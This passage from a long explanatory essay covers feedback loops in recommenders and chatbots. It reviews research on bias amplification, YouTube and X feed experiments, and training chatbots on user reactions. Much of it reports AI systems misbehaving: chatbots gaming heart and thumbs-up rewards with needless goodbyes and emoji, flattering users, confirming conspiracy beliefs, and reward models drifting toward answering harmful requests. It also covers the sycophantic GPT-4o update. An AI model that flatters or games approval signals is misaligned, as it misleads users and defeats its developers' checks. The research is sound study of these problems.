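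The ceiling is useless here because the initial error is 20 points. Multiplied by 5, that error is 100 points, and even multiplied by 2 it is 40, more than the 30 points left before every answer is "female". The first model was already 20 points off before any feedback, and the loop added only 5 to 7 more. Raising the human share of new labels from 20% to 50% improved the final result by only two points, though the figures had little room to differ. For a model this badly calibrated, fixing the model matters more than collecting more human labels.

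For the third task, the researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete sentences from a collection that included many toxic ones. Each of 13 rounds added 1,000 human completions and 4,000 model completions to the training data. One version of the model used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most probable candidates. The other used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations and returns the most likely one.

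| Bias statistic | Human text | First model | After 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic completions, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion, sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per completion, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The researchers counted quotation marks because repetitive completions tended to contain many of them. By that measure, sampling was far more stable than beam search. Toxicity fell under beam search, which most developers would welcome. Taori and Hashimoto call this amplification only because they measure distance from the human data in either direction. The experiment therefore supports the claim that sampling preserves a statistic better, but it is not an example of a loop making a model more toxic.

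Quotation marks under beam search also rose above the predicted ceiling. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because beam search has no calibration guarantee. But the researchers estimated δ from the first model's error, and the true δ, which covers every labelling the loop might produce, can be larger. A developer who estimates δ the same way could therefore calculate a limit that is too low, and the system could exceed it.

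The researchers also tried to make beam search behave like sampling by overtraining the model until it nearly memorised its data. After the last round, it produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7, but its perplexity on unseen text rose from 32 to 599, and the share of five-word sequences copied from the training data rose from 11% to 25%. Ordinary sampling produced 0.6 quotation marks per completion and copied only 2% of its five-word sequences, so the overtrained model is useful as evidence for the theory but not fit for release.

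Chatbot developers often give up consistent calibration on purpose. Meta's rejection sampling, for example, keeps only the best-scoring reply to make the new data differ from the old. Including some human text in every example is not a sufficient remedy either, since the gender gap still grew in the seeded run by Proskurina and colleagues.

### What users would have watched anyway

The argument from user demand concerns a different kind of loop. If someone watches a lot of far-right videos on YouTube, the recommender may have led them to those videos, or it may have responded to what they already wanted. Viewing records don't show what the person would have watched without recommendations. Bots that click on every suggestion show what the recommender offers, but not what a real person would have chosen.

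Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two. They selected 125 viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right content, from a representative panel of 87,988 American desktop users. For each history, four bots with their own accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same data on all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, with one choosing the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

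On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had chosen. The researchers scored each video by its channel's politics, with 0 as the average and anything above 0.16 as far right. The baseline gap between the bots' scores and the person's was 0.016 for random sidebar videos, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage. The gap widened by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60. It did not grow as the bots watched more, which is hard to reconcile with a recommender that leads people to increasingly extreme content.

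In another experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had always been moderate. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. It took even longer to change when the bots had watched more far-right videos first. A person who changes their mind can therefore stop getting most of their old recommendations fairly quickly if they choose different videos.

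This is strong evidence about how YouTube affects passive viewers, but the results may differ for viewers who seek out extreme videos. A bot that clicks at random measures the average recommendation. If a homepage offers fourteen mild videos and one extreme one, the bot will usually watch a mild one, while a person looking for the extreme one can find it every time. The experiment also took place after YouTube's 2019 changes to reduce borderline content, used only desktop histories, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

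Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found that users were in mild ideological echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour, and found no path to increasingly extreme material. But the recommender favoured videos similar to the current one, and the ideological range narrowed the longer people followed its recommendations. It also pushed users of every ideology toward moderately conservative content. Whether a study finds amplification may therefore depend on which bias statistic it uses, since a loop can reduce the diversity of recommendations without making them more extreme.

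The demand argument also depends on people's tastes staying fairly stable when recommendations change. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 7,851 people. Participants used a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, one group saw recommendations mostly from the same side, and another saw an equal mix of both sides. The recommendations affected which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their political attitudes.

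Participants watched at most five videos in one session, so the experiments can't rule out slower effects or larger effects on a few susceptible people. The title of the published version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), makes the short-term limit clearer. The change in viewing matters for a feedback loop even if attitudes stay the same. A recommender trained on those sessions would register the two groups as having different tastes, when their recommendations had been assigned at random.

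The strongest reply to the demand argument comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to use either the ranked feed or a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow, for about seven weeks in 2023. They assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed. Those in this group who were switched to the ranked feed became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift. Switching ranking off for people who already used it had no comparable effect on their views. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility toward the other party.

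The likely explanation is that people follow accounts the ranked feed shows them and then keep following them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to ranking followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on it. Gauthier and colleagues also compared what the two groups would see in a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5) for people who had spent the seven weeks with ranking. That estimate comes from the much smaller group who let a browser extension record their feeds.

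If a researcher later turned ranking off for these users, the accounts they followed would seem to reflect their own preferences, even though the algorithm had helped choose them. Experiments that only turn ranking off are therefore poor evidence for the demand argument. Personality differences may also have led the two groups to choose different feeds initially, which could explain part of the contrast between turning ranking on and turning it off. But those differences can't explain the effect of turning it on, because the users who switched were chosen at random.

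The YouTube and X results can both be right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took each person's history as given and studied what the recommender did next, while Gauthier and colleagues found that an algorithm helped create the history. Demand may well explain most of what a strong partisan watches now, but it is unknown how much of that demand came from earlier recommendations, and the answer may differ between platforms.

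### When the human data are not fresh

The theorem assumes that the inputs come from the same distribution in every round. That is reasonable for photo tagging, since a tagging model has little influence on what people photograph. A recommender, however, determines which items get reactions, so Taori and Hashimoto warn in an appendix that their results don't apply directly to recommenders.

The formula has no term for skew that comes from the choice of what to show, so using it anyway would be falsely reassuring. Every click comes from a person, so k would be 0 and the multiplier would be 1, which would imply that the loop can't amplify the model's initial error. But in the earlier example of two equally good posts, every like was genuine and the leading post still ended up far ahead.

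The theorem also assumes that the model does not influence the m human labels in each round. Suppose the people who label photos see the model's guess first, and their labels absorb half of the model's current skew. The developer would still record 20% of the new data as human, but by the same balance as before, the 200 human labels would count as only 100, and the ceiling in the first example would double from 0.10 to 0.20. If the labels absorbed nine tenths of the skew, the 200 would count as 20, and the ceiling would rise to 1.00.

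User reactions are vulnerable to this because recommendations affect what people watch within minutes and whom they follow for weeks. Text from the web has a similar problem, since people choose which machine-written passages to post and may edit them first. Designers also control less of a recommender's loop than the theory suggests. Stray and colleagues divide the loop into three links, of which an algorithm determines only the first. Engagement affects what the system shows, what it shows affects what people think, and what they think affects their engagement.

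To check whether the theorem's conditions hold, a developer would have to measure the calibration error on training sets with several known skews, because a model may copy a mild skew accurately but exaggerate a strong one. The developer would also need to know how much of the new data a model had produced. Google researchers once watermarked their system's translations so that they could recognise them in later training data, but this only works for text that carries the watermark.

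For engagement data, the developer would need a record of what users were shown as well as how they reacted. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) partly corrects for exposure by dividing a video's likes and comments by the number of views that came from recommendations. This accounts for how often TikTok recommended a video, but not for whether it picked the viewers most likely to enjoy it.

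*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a more thorough method, in which platforms record, alongside the item a user saw, another item the algorithm could have shown and the relative probability of the two. If a viewer could have received either a calm video or an angry one, and chance decided between them, the difference in reactions across many such viewers reveals the effect of showing the angry one. This works even if unrecorded traits influence both what people like and which pair of videos they might get. The method can't estimate the effect of items that the algorithm would never have shown to a given viewer.

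Checking whether the human data are fresh is harder. A developer could collect labels from people who haven't seen the model's guesses and compare those labels with the ones in the training data. For a recommender, the equivalent is a group of users who have never had ranked recommendations. The X experiment suggests that this group should consist of new users, because existing users would still be following accounts that the old ranking had led them to follow.

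## The case for training on user reactions

A stable feedback loop is useful only if its signals are worth learning from. Chatbot developers have mostly relied on paid annotators for those signals, but some researchers, including several at Meta, think ordinary users' reactions would be better.

Annotators follow guidelines that a company wrote, judge conversations they didn't start, and never have to use the answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, write that "the true objective is not to satisfy an annotator" but to serve the people who use the product. Someone who asks for a cover letter knows how formal it needs to be, while an annotator has to guess. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, add that the number of annotations depends on a company's labelling budget, whereas the number of user reactions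 grows with use, and the reactions change with people's needs.

Users also want different kinds of answers. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 people from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 50% preferred long, informative answers, 36% preferred concise ones, and the rest had no clear preference. A guideline that favoured either length would be wrong for many users.

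Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence for this view in *WildReward*. They trained a reward model on 186,000 chatbot replies without annotator rankings, using a language model to label each reply by how the user responded, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. On a test that pairs correct answers with wrong ones in a more appealing style, the reward model picked the correct answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model they tried. It did worse on an older general test, scoring 86.0% against the leading model's 95.1%. They also compared datasets of equal size and found that those with ten times as many users produced better reward models. This supports the claim that a large public can teach a model things that a small group of annotators can't.

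### How Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues first had to choose which reaction to use. Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase for thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a higher share of thumbs-down went with lower odds.

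This link is weak, since 8% higher odds of staying would raise a 50% retention rate to only 51.9%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who liked it from the start probably gave more hearts and also came back more often. The analysis therefore can't show that a chatbot that earns more hearts will keep more users.

Next, the researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so they built a dataset of a million replies in which 10% had a heart. The model reads up to ten turns of the conversation and estimates the probability that the latest reply will get a heart. Given one reply that got a heart and one that didn't, it scores the first higher 85% of the time.

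Meta then used this model to score ten earlier versions of its chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in live tests, so Meta can predict much of users' response before releasing a version. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, and a score can stop being reliable once a model trains on it, as happened with the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot.

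In the last step, Meta trained the assistant on three goals at once. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four replies, and training favoured the one that scored best. The heart model scored the replies to one set of prompts. Reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta had trained on annotators' judgments, scored the replies to the other two sets. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

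| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart rate rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The first gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 19%, and that is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same person. The second gain is clearly real, but it amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Nearly all replies got no heart under any version, so the test doesn't measure whether users liked those replies more or less.

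### What the hearts cost

The lower helpfulness scores may reflect a disagreement between users and annotators about what is helpful, since the helpfulness model learned from annotators. Such a disagreement is a less plausible explanation for the assistant's goodbyes. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. With the larger weight on hearts, the assistant began to overuse closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

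The heart model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably only useful for improving tone or style. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. They therefore seem to measure warmth fairly well, but they are a poor measure of whether a medical or legal answer was right.

Refusals are another problem, because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing a request, even when it should. The heart model gave low scores to some valid refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety model to compensate.

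Peng and colleagues found that a few wrongly labelled refusals can distort a reward model. They corrected the labels on 572 proper refusals that users had complained about, or 0.3% of their data. Without this correction, their smaller model's score on preferring a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its score on preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72% to 97%, presumably because it had learned to favour answering any request.

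### Learning from the next message

Developers may learn what was wrong with a reply from the user's next message, whereas a heart shows only that the user liked it. Jin and colleagues found that in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, the user tried a request again and included some feedback. Peng and colleagues, who used a stricter definition, counted 17% of follow-up messages as negative feedback and only 1% as positive.

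Jin and colleagues used these messages to have a model rewrite the disappointing reply, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. Their best-known result, a 77.9% win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, came from a different method, in which an existing reward model ranked 64 candidate replies using a summary of the user's past conversations. This result is good evidence for personalisation but weaker evidence that reactions can replace annotators, because such reward models usually learn from annotated comparisons.

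*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a method that needs neither a rewrite nor a reward model. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for one word. The model then calculates the probability of each word in its reply twice, first without the complaint and then with it. The training signal for a word is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If the probability of "water" drops from 40% to 4%, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in that position. When the user's next message changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing from it.

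Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected for signs of feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A model half that size improved from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding problems. With randomly chosen conversations, the larger model gained only 1.4 points. The method can't distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who is pushing the chatbot toward harmful answers. Their experiments on adapting to individual users used simulated users.

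One message can contain several kinds of feedback. A user might correct a fact, ask for a kitchen analogy and then request a poem. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split such messages into parts. The model learns a demand as default behaviour if any good answer would have to meet it, as with the corrected fact. Optional requests, like the analogy, train a separate component that decides whether a particular answer needs revising. The model learns nothing from the poem request because it is unrelated to the original task.

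On a test of learning from past feedback, learning from the separate parts of user messages raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.17 to 55.85, while learning from whole messages, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, raised it only to 49.56. But a language model simulated the user in that test, and its feedback was unusually clear. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones, and about 38% of the separate parts of real messages contained nothing reliable for the model to learn. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on real feedback, its win rate on held-out requests from real users rose by only about one percentage point.

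### Mouse and eye movements

Most people never comment on a reply, but they still read it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, published in June 2026, describes a study in which 59 paid crowd workers questioned chatbots about unfamiliar topics. Across 1,336 tasks, researchers recorded each worker's mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In 695 of the tasks, the worker compared two replies side by side. Models given only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding the mouse and eye data raised accuracy to 64%, partly because people tend to read more of a reply they like.

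The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had another language model score their replies from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that also used mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding eye data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam estimates are noisy. Training on the workers' stated choices raised the score by only 0.11, but it used a slightly different training method, so the comparison isn't good evidence that mouse movements are more informative than asking workers what they prefer.

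The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, which many users would not do. None of the trained models had more than 4 billion parameters. People may also linger on a reply because it is confusing. Tracking mouse and eye movements raises privacy concerns, which the researchers acknowledge.

### Is the feedback too noisy?

The main evidence against learning from follow-up messages is the 2025 study of chatbot feedback by Liu and colleagues. They collected conversations in which users complained, then had a stronger model write new replies, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. They trained smaller models to imitate these replies. For Mistral 7B trained on the WildChat data, including the complaint raised the score on a test of 80 short questions from 5.77 to 6.32 out of 10, but lowered the score on a harder test based on real requests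 from 51.66 to 31.80. Both versions still did far better on the harder test than the model did before this training, when it scored −19.01.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

They also found that praise can be misleading. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised chatbots for complying with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety rules. Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies they sampled, but they could still matter, since the 572 labels in Peng and colleagues' data were a much smaller share.

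Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied in September that the fault lies in the scoring. They asked models to improve flawed replies with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 real examples, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. A small model fixed it 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without it. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge picked that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, with ties counted as mistakes. The judge often chose improvements in style over a correction it had not detected.

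This is good evidence that users know things that models miss, but it only partly answers Liu and colleagues. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that the benefit lasts beyond the conversation. Liu and colleagues used the same language model to judge both tests, and feedback raised scores on the short questions, so a general bias against feedback in the judge can't easily explain the 20-point drop on the hard ones.

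Measuring success on real examples is also difficult. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each new reply had addressed the feedback, which favours replies written with that feedback in view. Its judgements matched a human check only weakly, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.81 on examples where the researchers had planted the errors. Feedback also raised the small model's success rate on those examples, from 42.7% to 77.9%.

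Before running the test on real examples, the researchers also removed feedback that reflected personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Only 47.9% of the feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the noise may therefore be valid information about one person that a developer shouldn't apply to everybody.

### Whether reactions track benefit

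The case for training on user reactions depends on those reactions tracking how much a reply helped, and users don't always know whether it did. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated small models that worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one customer-service setting, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. A separate model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Reading the reactions more accurately wouldn't have fixed this, because the customers didn't know the outcome. The developer would have needed a record of whether the agent had completed each request.

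Reactions also have to reflect benefit equally well for different users. Peng and colleagues' finding that more users produce a better reward model is encouraging, but it concerns average scores. Meta broke down its gains by type of conversation, not by type of user. If some people give hearts for useful answers and others mainly out of politeness, the heart model's 85% accuracy could be an average of very different figures for the two groups. Even a model that predicted hearts perfectly would then serve the first group better. Mouse data leaves out people on phones entirely.

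A developer could test this on tasks with a known outcome, such as whether code ran. For each group of users, the developer would check how often the reward model ranks the successful reply above the failed one. Suppose it does so 85% of the time for one group and 60% for another. Training on its scores would probably improve the chatbot more for the first group, and total hearts could keep rising while the second group gained little.

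## The case that reactions reward what pleases

Critics of training on user reactions say that a thumbs-up reflects how welcome an answer was as well as how good it was. Someone who has just been told they were right in a quarrel may not separate the two. This problem would remain even if users could see every fact, whereas a customer who thanks an agent for a refund that never went through is simply missing one. The critics argue that training on such ratings pushes a chatbot toward sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery.

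### Why more ratings don't help

Suppose a user describes a quarrel in which they were partly at fault. One reply tactfully tells them so and would get a thumbs-up from 60% of people in that position. Another takes their side and would get one from 70%. If a developer collects 100 ratings of each reply, the honest one will come out ahead by chance about 7% of the time. With 10,000 ratings of each, the flattering one will almost always come out ahead. The extra ratings remove the effect of chance, which makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

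Careless clicks are a milder problem. Suppose 70% of users liked the honest reply and 60% liked the other, but a third of users pressed a button at random. The honest reply's lead would shrink from 10 points to about 7, and a larger sample would still reveal it.

We can write a reply's average rating as q + λa, where q is its quality, a is how agreeable it is, and λ is how much weight users give agreeableness. Averaging over more people cancels their individual quirks but doesn't remove λa. If λ is 0.5, training will favor a more agreeable reply as long as it loses less than half a point of quality for each extra point of agreeableness. Most questions don't involve this trade-off, because a correct answer about a recipe or a spreadsheet also pleases people. Training on ratings can therefore improve a chatbot overall while making it worse when the truth is unwelcome.

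### How much people like agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and make amends.

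Participants still preferred the sycophantic model. Fortune (2026) reports that 13% more of them were likely to use it again than to return to the other model. According to PsyPost, they also rated the flattering models higher in quality and often described them as fair and honest. So a developer can't necessarily fix the problem by asking users to rate honesty instead of enjoyment, because the flattery affects that rating too.

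Hall and Hart found a question that did separate the two, in an experiment that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes the design in Korean. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

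People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. Thumbs-up ratings would probably reflect the enjoyment but not the learning. The standard chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. This would make sense if ordinary training already favors agreement, but the experiment didn't examine the chatbot's training.

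Lee points out that each person had only one conversation, on one kind of topic, and that Hall and Hart measured whether people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions. Someone having a bad day may also reasonably want comfort more than an argument.

Earlier work connects these preferences to training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied both human raters and the reward models that learn from them. According to Lee, both tended to choose answers that matched the user's opinion and sometimes chose a persuasive flattering answer over a correct one. Optimising a chatbot against the reward model sometimes made it less accurate.

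*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports evidence on the other side, from an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from moral to strategic. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, but its advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings because it also gave them useful information. Making it more sycophantic weakened that effect, but participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version.

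These results are hard to reconcile with a large λ in every setting. The difference may come from what people had at stake, since admitting fault in one's own relationship hurts more than changing one's mind about a decision in an experiment. If so, the bias is concentrated in personal advice, and an average over all of a chatbot's conversations will understate it there.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

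OpenAI ran into this problem when it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weights on those signals determine how the chatbot behaves. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

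The same update included changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations and to how fresh its data were. OpenAI's early assessment was that all these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, and that this probably amplified the shift.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it individually. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest reply scores 0.30 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and that each of three changes shifts the difference 0.12 points toward the flattering reply. The honest reply still wins after any one or two changes, but with all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06. A team that tested the changes one at a time would never have seen the flattering reply win.

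OpenAI tested the combined model, and its automated evaluations in areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, the small group given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether to release the update despite the testers' unease, given that users seemed to like it, and it released it.

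The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the chatbot, so it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. Comparing two versions in a live test guards against many mistakes, but if users reward flattery, the more flattering version will score higher.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results are good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to try an early testing phase with volunteers. These are mostly changes to how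 OpenAI checks a model, and they do not include dropping the thumbs signal.

The episode is strong evidence that tests based on user approval can miss sycophancy. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI described no experiment that removed only that signal.

### Four biases in Meta's user signals

Engineers at Meta came to distrust user ratings while trying to make the company's character chatbot more engaging. In a small study, Nie and colleagues at Meta predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or send another message. These predictions largely agreed with their main reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better, so the signals did contain information. But the team judged them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could raise its predicted ratings without giving better replies. They list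 four reasons.

Users often give feedback late. They tend not to rate a chatbot's clarifying question, and instead give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. Training on those ratings rewards the answer but not the question that made it possible, so the model learns to favor wordy answers over clarifying questions. This may also be why the assistant that Meta trained on heart reactions asked fewer follow-up questions.

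As with hearts, users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, so the prediction model associates pleasantries with success. Nie and colleagues say that this reproduces the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, because a needless "good night" is irritating, while telling someone that a reckless decision is brave could do serious harm.

The balance of positive and negative ratings also varies between uses, so a model can predict ratings partly from the use, without judging the quality of the reply. Suppose half of all rated replies come from romantic role-play, where 90% of ratings are positive, and half from image generation, where 50% are. Given one liked and one disliked reply, a model that uses only this difference, and picks at random when both replies come from the same use, will pick the liked one about 74% of the time. Despite this accuracy, the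 model would be useless for choosing between two replies to the same request. Part of the heart model's 85% accuracy could have a similar source, since hearts were not spread evenly over topics.

The prediction models also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed satisfied earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply. Someone who has enjoyed a story for ten turns may still give a dull eleventh turn a thumbs-up.

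Only the bias from the ends of conversations directly concerns flattery. The others are errors about which reply earned the reaction, but they are just as systematic, so collecting more ratings with the same timing would not remove them. A developer could correct for the uneven ratios by comparing replies only within one use. Giving a clarifying question its share of the credit is harder, because it requires some way to judge how much the question helped.

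### Version 12 and the successful versions

Nie and colleagues say that these biases and the failure of their twelfth version led them to use the predictions only to help select training data.

Meta judged each version by two measures, breadth and depth, over a week-long test. Breadth is roughly how often the average user was active, and depth is the amount of activity per person who used the chatbot. Version 12, which had the misleadingly high reward-model score, lowered depth by 2.9% and raised breadth by 0.05%. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 later raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Seven of the eight versions Meta released publicly improved engagement.

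The chatbot overfitted to a reward model that had learned mainly from annotators, so the failure doesn't show that users' ratings misled the chatbot. Version 12 also used a lot of emoji, which the developers later reduced, but emoji use had also spiked in version 11, one of their best releases.

The successes are also hard to interpret, because Meta defined success as engagement, so a chatbot that flattered people into coming back would have counted as a success. From the first version to the fifteenth, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Meta tracked characteristics including preachiness, emoji and needless refusals, but not unwarranted agreement with the user, so the figures don't show whether the chatbot became warmer or more sycophantic.

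Another of Meta's experiments shows that the reward does not cause every change in a chatbot's style. The engineers removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so the chatbot could gain nothing by using them. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A flattering tone could persist in the same way after a developer corrected the reward.

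### Ratings of conversations that could mislead people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how users rate conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that may undermine their judgment. A conversation has what the paper calls disempowerment potential if it could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some of the conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy, called a partner "toxic", or scripted a courtship, message by message.

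Severe cases are rare. The most common type, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. To study ratings, the researchers had a language model classify a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't arise merely because people who discuss relationships rate more generously than people who write code.

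The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but far below average when they seemed to have adopted a judgment or taken an action that wasn't really their own. The method partly explains this contrast, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of the second kind of case. Still, the result fits the idea that ratings reflect only the harm people notice, since a person who believes in a conspiracy because a chatbot confirmed it has no reason to press thumbs-down.

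The study has several limits, most of which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a detailed answer and hardly noticed the chatbot's agreement. The study didn't test whether the same users would have preferred a less disempowering reply. People who choose to rate may differ from those who don't, the classifier made mistakes, and Claude's users may not resemble other chatbots' users. The results show that disempowerment potential and approval are correlated, but they can't show that one causes the other.

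Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated data over the year. The researchers can't attribute the rise to any single cause. It might look like a feedback loop if Anthropic had trained on those ratings, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started giving ratings.

### Balancing one signal against another

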